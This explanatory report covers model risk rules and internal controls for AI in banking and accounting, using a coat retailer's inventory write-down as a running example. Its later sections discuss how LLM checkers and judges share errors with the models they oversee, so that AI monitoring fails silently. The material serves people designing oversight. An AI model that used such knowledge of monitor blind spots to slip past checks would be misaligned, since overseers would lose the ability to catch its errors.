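| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex methods only | Also methods whose output is not a number |
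| Fixed rules with no theory behind them | No separate treatment | Excluded | Relevant controls if the rules matter to decisions |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exclusion |

Under the British approach, a large retailer's 15% discount rule would deserve some of the same checks as its forecast. The Bank of England also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework and to report to its audit committee at least once a year on how well it manages the models behind its financial reporting. That is more relevant to the missing write-down than anything in SR 26-2, which mentions errors in financial statements only as one possible consequence of a bad model.

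### The gap for AI agents

The American agencies' guidance covers ordinary machine learning but leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank's agent takes a default estimate from a learned model and then approves the loan by itself, the guidance covers the estimate but not the agent. The bank has to work out suitable controls for the agent from its own risk management. The American Banker contributor agrees that the old rules suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without replacing them. When agents in a network work with each other's output, a single error can spread before anyone has tested the whole network.

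In April the agencies promised to ask banks formally about their use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future", according to an OCC press release (2026). *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the request had apparently not appeared by early December. The agencies had already asked banks about AI in March 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). In a separate, more recent request, the FDIC alone asked for comments on how it examines banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

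People familiar with the examinations told Reuters in October that the three agencies were already asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and whether they can audit the decisions and shut the agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework that the OCC published for its own examiners on 4 November. The title uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and its main principle is that controls could grow with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*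 (2026) notes that the OCC suggests stating an agent's permitted tasks in terms that someone can test. Activity outside those tasks, such as repricing boots when the agent only has permission to price coats, may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that gives varying answers or changes when its supplier updates it. Specialists would then have to keep a set of standard cases and repeat their tests after each update. But the framework mostly lists topics to consider and gives few definite answers on how to validate an agent. It creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

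### Cost, delay and scarce experts

Bowman has called for lighter oversight requirements for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). Since 2025, the OCC has also made clear that community banks need not validate their models every year (OCC, 2026, *Model Risk Management*). But Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the three agencies to rescind recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers because she thinks the limits leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks (FedScoop).

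A private company can easily compare the cost of testing with one plausible loss. At 55 dollars, the retailer would sell all 10,000 coats within ten weeks and keep 500,000 dollars after selling costs. At 75 dollars, it would sell 4,000 coats and keep 280,000. If the 6,000 leftover coats bring in 20 dollars each after costs, the total is 400,000, so the wrong price costs the retailer 100,000 dollars. Three weeks of a specialist's time at 1,000 dollars a day costs 15,000. The test is worth paying for if it has more than a 15% chance of preventing the mistake, and a smaller chance is enough if the same model also prices other products. A shop with 500 coats would lose only 5,000 dollars and should spend its money elsewhere. The agencies' idea of materiality leads to the same conclusion.

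The effect of validation across many companies is much less certain. American Banker's contributor attributes part of the 2008 financial crisis to models that underestimated how far losses would occur together and that had received too little independent challenge. That is plausible, and the bank that lends to 1,000 people who depend on one car plant has the same weakness on a small scale. But the agencies base their guidance on supervisory experience and industry comments, and they cite no comparison of losses between banks that test their models thoroughly and banks that don't.

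Delay is a more serious objection for a retailer than for a bank. If specialists need three weeks and the system retrains itself every week, each version is out of date before they have approved it. They can instead validate the retraining procedure once and run a short set of tests on every new version. For example, they could withhold any version whose coat forecast moves by more than 20% without a matching change in sales. The short tests will miss some faults that a full test would find, but waiting is also risky, since last year's model may be worse than an untested new one.

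Experts who can do this work are hard to find outside finance, and even banks are unevenly equipped. *One inventory, one lifecycle* reports research by Moody's with Risk.net in which 67% of investment banks but only 52% of commercial banks described their model governance as mature, meaning that they had an inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks rated themselves, and Moody's advises banks on this subject. A retailer could hire an outside specialist for a few weeks a year, which the American agencies accept for banks that properly oversee the work. The specialist would be independent and probably competent, but would not know, for example, that a rival chain is about to close. The head of the coat department has to supply such information, so the retailer should make sure the two talk before the specialist writes the report.

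## Treating AI as part of accounting controls

Many accountants and regulators see AI as one more source of possibly wrong figures and want to check it with existing accounting controls, without a new set of rules. Few retailers employ anyone who can test a forecasting model, but they all keep books, and accountants have long had to work with figures they can't fully trust. A warehouse clerk may miscount stock, so companies count it again. A buyer may invent a supplier and pay himself, so companies match each invoice to an order and a delivery, and have someone other than the buyer release the payment.

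Accountants call such procedures internal control over financial reporting. The procedures give reasonable assurance, but no guarantee, that a company's accounts are reliable. In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive rules, and for the time being he pointed companies to existing control frameworks (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). Some corporate controllers agree. The framework that a group of them wrote for FEI (2026), an American association of finance executives, fits AI into the law and the controls that their companies already follow.

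### COSO's framework

Accounting controls mostly follow a framework by COSO, a committee of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes the 2013 version as the one companies most commonly use to evaluate their financial reporting controls. On 23 February 2026 the committee published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which applies the framework's five components to AI.

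The control environment covers who is responsible and what conduct the company accepts. In its risk assessment, the coat retailer would work out what could make its accounts wrong, such as a forecast based only on cold winters. Control activities are the checks themselves, such as a second person approving a write-down. Information and communication means telling the accountants about a new version of the forecast before they use it. Monitoring, in COSO's sense, includes finding out whether all these checks still work.

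COSO then names five characteristics of generative AI that affect the design of controls:

- Its output is a matter of probability, and it can be wrong while sounding certain. Companies should treat outputs as "claims requiring validation", much as an accountant treats a supplier's statement of what the company owes.
- It changes often. A supplier may update the model overnight, so a yearly risk assessment comes too late.
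- It multiplies errors as easily as good work. A clerk who misunderstands the write-down rule gets her own products wrong, while an agent could get all 3,000 wrong in one night.
- Almost anyone can use it. Dusza notes that only a small group of people could change traditional financial systems, whereas companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment with AI.
- It can help to check other AI.

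COSO wrote this for generative AI, in which it includes agents. The coat forecast uses an older kind of machine learning, but COSO says its principles frequently apply to other AI, and it lists demand forecasts among its examples. The American bank supervisors covered learned forecasts but left out generative AI and agents. A company that uses an agent to turn a learned forecast into journal entries would need ideas from both.

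COSO sorts AI into eight types by what it does, because product names change quickly. All eight could help value the coats.

| Capability type | Possible task at the coat retailer |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the cost per coat from suppliers' invoices |
| Data transformation and integration | Combine sales from the shops and the website |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match invoices to deliveries and post them |
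| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Collect the figures, prepare a write-down and send it for approval |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecast the selling price |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flag products that sell far more slowly than forecast |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarise the accounting rules for stock |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answer the accountant's questions in a chat |

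The list helps a company trace how an error in one figure affects others. If the system misreads an invoice and records a cost of 50 dollars per coat instead of 60, the write-down is zero even with the correct price of 55 dollars, because the recorded cost equals the net realisable value of 50 dollars.

COSO wants each tool to have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to change it. Employees at Two Sigma knew about the weaknesses for four years, and a named owner could have acted on that knowledge. Choosing an owner is difficult for the retailer because its coat and finance departments both use the forecast. An owner from the coat department might leave a fault uncorrected if it affects only the accounts, so the owner should probably be someone senior enough to stop both departments from using the forecast.

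### Minimum controls for postings and forecasts

For each capability type, COSO lists risks, controls and metrics. Two of the types matter most for the coats.

| | Transaction processing and reconciliation | Judgment and forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Define who may post; separate configuration from review | Qualified reviewers for all material output; rules on who signs off |
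| Risk assessment | Size of the automated transactions; fraud through changed settings | Complete and current sources; bias; effect of changing the main assumptions |
| Control activities | Tested confidence threshold for automatic posting; exceptions go to a person; several people approve any change of settings; periodic manual reconciliation | Citations; a record of reviewers' disagreements; tests on past data; a competing model |
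| Information and communication | Live overview of exceptions; reasons for overrides; full record of unattended postings | Sources, model version and known limitations in the decision memo |
| Monitoring | Trends in errors and reversals; length of the exception queue; a review after each change | Comparison with actual results; investigation of large differences; independent challenge |
| Metrics | Share of automatic postings within tolerance; age of exceptions; reversal and override rates | Average percentage error; rate of fabricated content in samples; share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off |

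When a system matches an invoice to a delivery, it can attach a confidence score to the match, and the company lets it post only matches that score above a set threshold. The score doesn't measure how often the system is right, so someone has to test it on old matches with known answers. Suppose 4 of 2,000 matches with scores above 0.95 were wrong, but 60 of 1,000 with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 were. The company would be sensible to set the threshold at 0.95 and send the rest to a person.

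At the end of a busy month, somebody lowers the threshold for accepting matches automatically to 0.90. Another 1,000 matches now go straight into the books, and about 60 of them are wrong. COSO calls this "threshold creep". The queue of exceptions gets shorter and people clear it faster, so two of the usual figures improve while the control gets worse. The reversal rate would eventually rise, but only if someone finds the errors.

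The metric for forecasts can mislead too. The average percentage error takes, for each product,

|actual sales − forecast| / actual sales

and averages the results. For the coats, with 400 sold against a forecast of 1,000, the error is 600/400, or 150%. If the retailer has 99 other products with errors of 10% each, the average over all 100 is only 11.4%. A manager who sees 11.4% on a dashboard would have no reason to think about coats. COSO leaves it to each company to decide what level of any metric is acceptable.

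### The write-down from source data to posting

Suppose the accountant has seen January's poor sales and settled on a price of 55 dollars. An AI agent then prepares the journal entry. It takes the quantity of 10,000 coats from the warehouse count, the cost of 60 dollars from the suppliers' invoices, the price from the accountant's valuation and the selling cost of 5 dollars from the shops' expense records. With each figure, it stores the file, the file's version and how it obtained the figure.

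Ordinary software then calculates 10,000 × (60 − (55 − 5)) = 100,000 dollars. A language model could do this too, but it might occasionally get the sum wrong, and COSO advises companies to consider whether simpler technology would be more reliable. The agent drafts the entry, which like every journal entry has two equal sides:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down of stock (expense) | 100,000 | |
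| Stock of coats | | 100,000 |

The agent attaches the count, the invoices, the January sales, the rivals' prices and the calculation, and sends everything to a person for approval. In COSO's example, a reconciliation agent posts an item without review only if its confidence exceeds the tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. The retailer could make it a policy that all write-downs go to a person. The agent's confidence that it copied the 55 dollars correctly may be very high, but that doesn't show whether customers will pay that price.

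Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or system can request, approve and carry it out. Someone who wants to steal or hide a mistake then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch honest errors. For the coats, the agent prepares the entry, the accountant approves it, and an employee in the technology department maintains the agent. Neither the agent nor that employee can approve the agent's entries, and the accountant cannot change the agent's settings.

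Separating configuration from approval is the newer part, and many companies may overlook it. A finance manager whose bonus is tied to profit, and who can also edit the agent's instructions, could tell it to value stock at list prices, making the write-down disappear, and then approve the valuation himself. Anyone checking only the approvals would find them in order. Agents that assign work can also break the separation of roles by accident, for example by sending an entry for approval to the person who asked for it. In a team as small as Garner Health's, with four accountants, one person may have to hold two of these roles, and somebody outside the team should then read the list of changes.

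COSO wants companies to control prompts, thresholds and data sources as they do other controlled settings, recording every version and approval and keeping a way to restore the previous version. Prompts need this control even if they look like informal notes, because replacing "current prices of comparable coats" with "list prices" would change the year's profit by 100,000 dollars. Deloitte recommends recording the model and its version, the prompts, the main inputs and outputs, and the approvals. The outputs are worth keeping because a generative model may answer the same question differently later. With these records, the accountant can explain to an auditor in March why the system proposed no write-down in December and one of 100,000 dollars in January.

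After approval, the accounting software posts the entry. Suppose the connection then fails, so the agent receives no confirmation and posts the entry again. The books now show coats worth 400,000 dollars instead of 500,000. The accountant leaves the duplicate in place and prepares a third entry, which swaps the debit and credit and refers to the duplicate. A colleague approves it, and all three entries stay visible. The agent's owner still has to prevent a repetition, perhaps by giving each entry a number that the software accepts only once. A single reversal may be due to chance, but 40 in the month after an update would suggest that the update caused them.

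### How many entries to check

If a company's AI prepares 50,000 entries a month, people can check only a sample. When a share p of all entries is wrong, a random sample of n entries includes at least one wrong entry with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have at least a 95% chance of including a wrong entry, a random sample needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) entries, or roughly 3/p, where p is the share of entries that are wrong. The checker needs 59 entries if 5% are wrong, 299 if 1% are wrong, and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong.

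A clean sample of 59 therefore gives the company good evidence against an error rate of 5% or more, but it would also occur about three times in ten if 2% of the entries were wrong, which is 1,000 errors a month at 50,000 entries. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, she needs a clean sample of 119 for the same evidence against a 5% error rate, because she would flag only 2.5% of the entries she checked.

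Each sample also applies to only one version of the system. If the supplier updates the model twice in a year, a sample from January provides little evidence about entries from November, so the company needs to sample 59 entries for each of the three versions. COSO asks for sampling after any change to the posting threshold.

To find a missing entry such as the coat write-down, the accountant has to sample from the stock list instead and check whether each sampled product needs a write-down. If the coats are the only wrong line among 3,000, a random sample of 59 lines has about a 2% chance of including them. Auditors often improve the odds by sampling dollars instead of lines, so that a product's chance of selection grows with its value. If the retailer's stock is worth $30 million, the coats, at $600,000, make up 2% of it, and a random sample of 59 dollars has about a 70% chance of including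 at least one from the coats.

### How external auditors test the controls

An external auditor typically begins by following one write-down from the warehouse count to the ledger. The auditor then checks a sample of entries to confirm that each has supporting evidence, that different people prepared and approved it, and that it was approved before it was posted. For the AI tool, the auditor might ask the accountant to try to change a prompt, which the system should refuse. The auditor might also compare the changes that took effect with the approved ones, and can recalculate some write-downs from the original documents. If the controls work, the auditor needs to do less direct testing of the stock figures.

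One correct result for each kind of case is often enough to show that a fixed program works, if there is also evidence that nobody has altered it since. A generative model may handle the same case differently tomorrow, so one correct answer proves little. Deloitte says both companies and auditors have to move from point-in-time checks to continuous monitoring.

The evidence an auditor needs also depends on how the company uses the AI. In COSO's example, a tool matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the postings based only on the tool's output. Because the company then relies on the AI for its control, it has to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, justify its sampling, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for someone else to assess the control. If an employee independently repeats the match for all items or a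 sample, less evidence about the tool may be enough, but the company loses some of the time the tool was meant to save.

FEI's controllers would rather test results than try to audit the inside of a "black box". They could, for example, give the agent 50 old write-downs with known answers and count its mistakes. This is practical, though controllers also have an interest in rules they can easily meet. Deloitte advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what counts as sufficient evidence, since a company that didn't keep its prompts in February can't produce them at year-end.

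American auditors of larger listed companies give a separate opinion on these controls. The audit industry's association, CAQ, cites an SEC estimate that a proposed rule would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need this opinion. The association has an interest in the outcome because audit firms would lose work. Exempt companies would still need controls, but their auditors would no longer report on whether the controls work.

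### What audit regulators have said

American regulators have mostly repeated that existing duties apply. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, was more open to change in December 2025. He said that accounting and auditing frameworks had to keep pace with AI and that his office was beginning to explore whether the rules on auditors' independence needed updating (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025)). EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026) reports that SEC staff also expect auditors to consider a client's use of AI when they assess risks.

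A year after Hohl's remarks, his office published the reminders that Dusza had hinted at in June. According to Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), the office says that existing laws and control frameworks remain valid and that management cannot pass responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier. It also acknowledges that opaque AI systems carry different risks from older software. It finds that companies so far use AI mainly for research and document review, though some have begun to use it in closing their books.

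The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Christina Ho, then a board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that audit firms needed principles for validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). The board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis require auditors to investigate items their software flags, but they don't address AI specifically, as the Californian accountants' society CalCPA points out. By May 2026 the board had received dozens of letters urging it to put AI and private equity's investments in audit firms at the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

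George Botic, another member, worries about how future auditors will learn to review an AI's work if they have never done that work as juniors. He raised the question in PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, an April 2026 speech in which he spoke for himself. An auditor who has only read finished valuations may not know that a pile of unsold coats in January is a warning sign, as someone who has valued stock by hand would.

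In its *Thematic Review* (2025), Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) examined how the six largest audit firms test and approve the automated tools they use in audits. These included machine learning that searches all of a client's journal entries for unusual ones. The firms tested whether a tool worked before they released it, but none formally measured its effect on audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and a firm could not have shown from such records that its tools helped auditors find more errors. The evidence dates largely from spring 2024, and the firms said they wanted to improve.

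Most of the firms formally retested a tool only after a change to it, which does not protect them against drift. A tool that has learned what normal journal entries look like may become less useful as clients change their business. One firm required a new test at least every three years.

In March 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and agents, which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three risks: the output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse good output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when people follow it correctly. In one of its examples, an auditor asks an AI tool to assess a client's controls one by one and then combine the results. Nobody has told the tool to look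 for weaknesses that several controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable.

### When a correct entry rests on a bad forecast

Critics can object that the accounts may be wrong even if all these controls work. If the system had forecast a price of 60 dollars for the coats, the write-down would be 50,000 dollars, half of what it should be. The entry could still have supporting evidence, proper approval, correct arithmetic and a complete log, and an auditor who checked only those things would find no fault.

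COSO says a forecast needs its own controls, so it treats judgment and forecasting as a separate capability type. The controls are largely the tests that bank specialists use, including an error tolerance set in advance. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains a sales model or returns to an earlier version when the model's error exceeds the tolerance for two consecutive periods.

For the coats, this works if a period is a week. With a tolerance of 25%, the first two weeks of January, each 60% below forecast, would set off the alarm in time to correct the accounts. If a period is a month, the alarm comes at the end of February, when the books may have closed and most of the winter is over. The prescribed remedy is also doubtful. An earlier version of the model was trained on the same winters and would probably forecast a similar price, and two weeks of new data may not be enough to retrain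 it. The accountant would do better to enter 55 dollars by hand.

In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The team noticed at the end of the month, when it compared expenses with its expectations, but closing the books took longer and the team had to make an adjustment the following month. It then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a regular review of the system's logic, and limits beyond which a person must investigate. COSO gives no figures and doesn't name the company.

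The comparison worked because the team expected an expense every month and noticed when it was missing. A write-down of zero does not look unusual, so the retailer has to compare something else, such as sales with the forecast. COSO's controls can catch the coat error only if someone at the retailer has thought of the right comparison.

Even then, correcting the accounts does not change the price in the shops. COSO's framework also covers a company's operations, so the retailer could require the accountant to alert the coat department whenever the valuation price and the shop price differ by more than 10%. An external auditor has little reason to insist on this, because the accounts are right with or without the alert.

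## Having software check the AI

People can't read everything that a fast system produces, so many finance teams want software to check all of it and pass them only the exceptions. For example, a small alert program can compare each product's valuation price with its shop price, for all 3,000 products, every night. Checking everything also catches errors that a sample would probably miss. Suppose 10 of a month's 50,000 entries are wrong. A random sample of 59 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. A program that reads all 50,000 will read every wrong entry, though it may not detect the error.

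Automation can save a lot of time. Aaron Levine of Prophix told The Daily Upside that bank reconciliations used to take up a chunk of someone's day, and that his team now reviews automated ones in minutes. But Alyona Mysko of Fuelfinance pointed out that a finance team that builds its own agents is building software that somebody on the team then has to maintain. A team that builds its own checker has to maintain that too.

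### An idea from the 1980s

*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for the company's internal auditors. AT&T had large systems that ran in real time and left no paper records for auditors to examine. The software took key measurements from those systems and displayed them on the auditors' screens. An earlier account from Bell Labs, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), contrasts this method, which accountants now call continuous auditing, with traditional auditing.

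At AT&T, the software collected and displayed the figures for auditors to interpret. COSO now suggests that generative AI can do some of the interpreting, for example by comparing the outputs of several independent models to find inconsistencies, bias or drift. COSO also accepts a comparison with a fixed benchmark calculation. The evidence so far casts doubt on whether two AI models are in fact independent.

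### Rules, anomaly detectors and language models

The simplest checker applies fixed rules. It might test whether the cost of a coat in the books matches the supplier's invoice, or whether the value of stock in the ledger equals the number of coats in the warehouse times the value per coat. The second test is a reconciliation, which compares two records that should agree. It would catch the write-down that the agent posted twice. Rules give the same answer every time and don't share a language model's weaknesses, but they only catch errors that somebody anticipated. In one of COSO's examples, a shipping company changed its data format and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The team then added a nightly comparison of the expected fields with those received.

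A rule can also catch the wrong coat price if it compares sales with the forecast. Suppose the retailer flags every product that sells less than 60% of its forecast in a week, and 5% of its 3,000 products do so by bad luck. The accountant then gets 150 false alarms a week. If the rule requires two bad weeks in a row, and one bad week doesn't make the next more likely, the number falls to 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 8. A warm fortnight would produce more, because it would lower coat sales in both weeks. Waiting the extra week costs about 10,000 dollars on the coats, a tenth of what the wrong price costs over the winter.

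Statistical anomaly detectors don't need anyone to describe the error beforehand. They learn what normal entries look like and flag unusual ones. A basic version computes, for each entry,

z = (amount − average amount) / standard deviation

and flags entries with a large z, positive or negative. If a part usually costs 100 dollars with a standard deviation of 10, a price of 150 gives a z of 5, which almost never happens by chance if prices follow a bell curve. A price of 102 gives 0.2, so the purchasing system that pays 2 dollars too much would never set off an alarm on a single purchase. Nor would the coats, because most products have a write-down of zero. And if a fault was already present in the data from which the detector learned, the detector treats the fault as normal.

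A second language model can judge the first one's work by reading the documents behind it. It could compare the 75-dollar valuation with a news report about a rival's closing sale and flag the conflict, which a z-score can't do. Anthropic has had an AI manager supervise an AI shopkeeper. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

### The arithmetic of independence

If the first system gets 2% of entries wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, 0.2% of all entries (0.02 × 0.1) contain an undetected error. With 50,000 entries a month, that is 100 errors. If the two systems share weaknesses and the checker misses half of the errors, the undetected errors rise to 1% of all entries, or 500 a month.

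It takes surprisingly little overlap to get from 100 to 500. Let both systems answer the same yes-or-no question about each entry, such as whether a product needs a write-down. The first is wrong with probability p, the second with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Both are then wrong with probability

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the probability that both systems are wrong is 0.002 + 0.042ρ. A correlation of 0.19 raises it to 1%. At 0.43, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, the checker misses every error the first system makes, although it still answers 90% of questions correctly. A company that measures only the checker's overall accuracy would not notice that it misses these errors.

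### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random wrong answers. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for developer, design and size.

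Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. Each model used as the judge overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This finding applies to companies that use their strongest model to check a cheaper one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the Qwen model). The researchers also compared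 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Those models are now old, but their successors have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs, and was right 91% to 93% of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but it was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Each model made only about 30 errors, so that correlation is uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% interval is 0.42.

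A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

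Larger panels have done little better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first. On the main test of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli treated the answer most of 100 people gave as correct, but people often disagreed on these items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

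None of these experiments involved bookkeeping, and a checker in a finance department can look at the invoice, whereas the judges had no such document to consult. Two models that misremember the same fact may still both copy a cost of 60 dollars correctly from an invoice. The results probably apply more to questions of judgement, such as whether a falling market justifies a write-down.

Buying the second model from another company doesn't solve this. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than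 the three frontier models from different companies, because the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel did better than those three on a second, harder set of questions about safety.

Different evidence is likely to help more than a different model. A list of rivals' prices would be a better check on the coat forecast than a second model's forecast from the same sales history. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual claims. When a panel of models accepts a claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, it also checks the claim against sources.

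### Asking a model to judge the whole strategy

A company could also ask a language model whether a pricing or lending strategy makes sense as a whole. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested a similar use with two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and one submitted to a competition. Language models compared pairs of businesses from the same industry and predicted which was more likely to succeed.

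AI models' single judgments were poor. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports how often a model gave the same verdict after the researchers swapped the order of the two businesses being compared. GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent, at 80.9%, and GPT-3.5 was the least, at 29.9%. Choosing at random would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored below that because it tended to favour a business for its position on the page.

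Pooling many judgments from several models, prompts and assigned roles, such as founder or investor, worked much better. The pooled scores correlated with human experts' scores at about 0.67 in both sets. They matched the experts' top choice in 5 of 10 industries in the first set and 4 of 10 in the second. Random picks would match in one or two industries if each industry had six businesses. People without expertise matched in 2 of 10 in the first set. Using more judgments helped more than using more varied ones. That fits the research on shared errors, since repetition averages out a preference for whichever business comes first but not any belief that all the models share.

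The models in that experiment are several generations old, and they were measured against expert opinion, not whether the businesses succeeded. Expert opinion is also an unreliable measure. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* collected about 3,000 expert scores on 300 product ideas and found that the experts often disagreed. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, was more favourable to language models, concluding from an accelerator programme and a start-up competition that they could evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

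More recent work still finds that language models' verdicts are unstable. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that results change substantially with the wording of the prompt, the context and the choice of model, even in simple tasks. It also reviews studies in which models gave higher scores to longer and more polished texts and lower scores to statements such as "I might be wrong". An accountant who admits that 55 dollars is uncertain could thus score worse than a system that states 75 without qualification. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models rated assessments of the risk that merchants pose to payment companies. The models had different biases, and hiding who wrote the assessments reduced these biases by about a quarter on average but did not reverse them.

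A supplier's update can also change the judge's scores, so Camuffo and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of cases after each update. If a wrong evaluation would do more harm than the efficiency gains are worth, they would use such a judge only for advice under strict human oversight, or not at all. A retailer could reasonably let the judge suggest weaknesses in its pricing for the head of the coat department to look into, but it should not accept a good score in place of a test.

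### When the number of alerts falls

Every checker needs a threshold for what to report. A threshold that is too high lets errors through, but one that is too low produces so many alerts that people stop reading them carefully, which COSO calls alert fatigue. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting turned many good matches into exceptions and delayed the monthly close by two days.

The trade-off is between precision, the share of alerts that point to a real error, and recall, the share of real errors that lead to an alert. A company can calculate precision from its own alerts. It normally can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know about the errors that the checker missed.

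If a checker produces 1,400 alerts in January and 770 in February, either the bookkeeping has improved or somebody has raised the threshold and the checker now misses more errors.

| | January | February, fewer errors | February, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Real errors found | 900 | 270 | 600 |
| False alarms | 500 | 500 | 170 |
| Alerts | 1,400 | 770 | 770 |
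| Precision | 64% | 35% | 78% |
| Errors missed | 100 | 30 | 400 |
| Planted errors found, out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Precision is misleading here. It falls when the books improve, because there are fewer real errors but the same number of false alarms, and it rises when the checker gets worse. A manager who watched only alerts and precision would wrongly conclude that the team in the last column was doing well.

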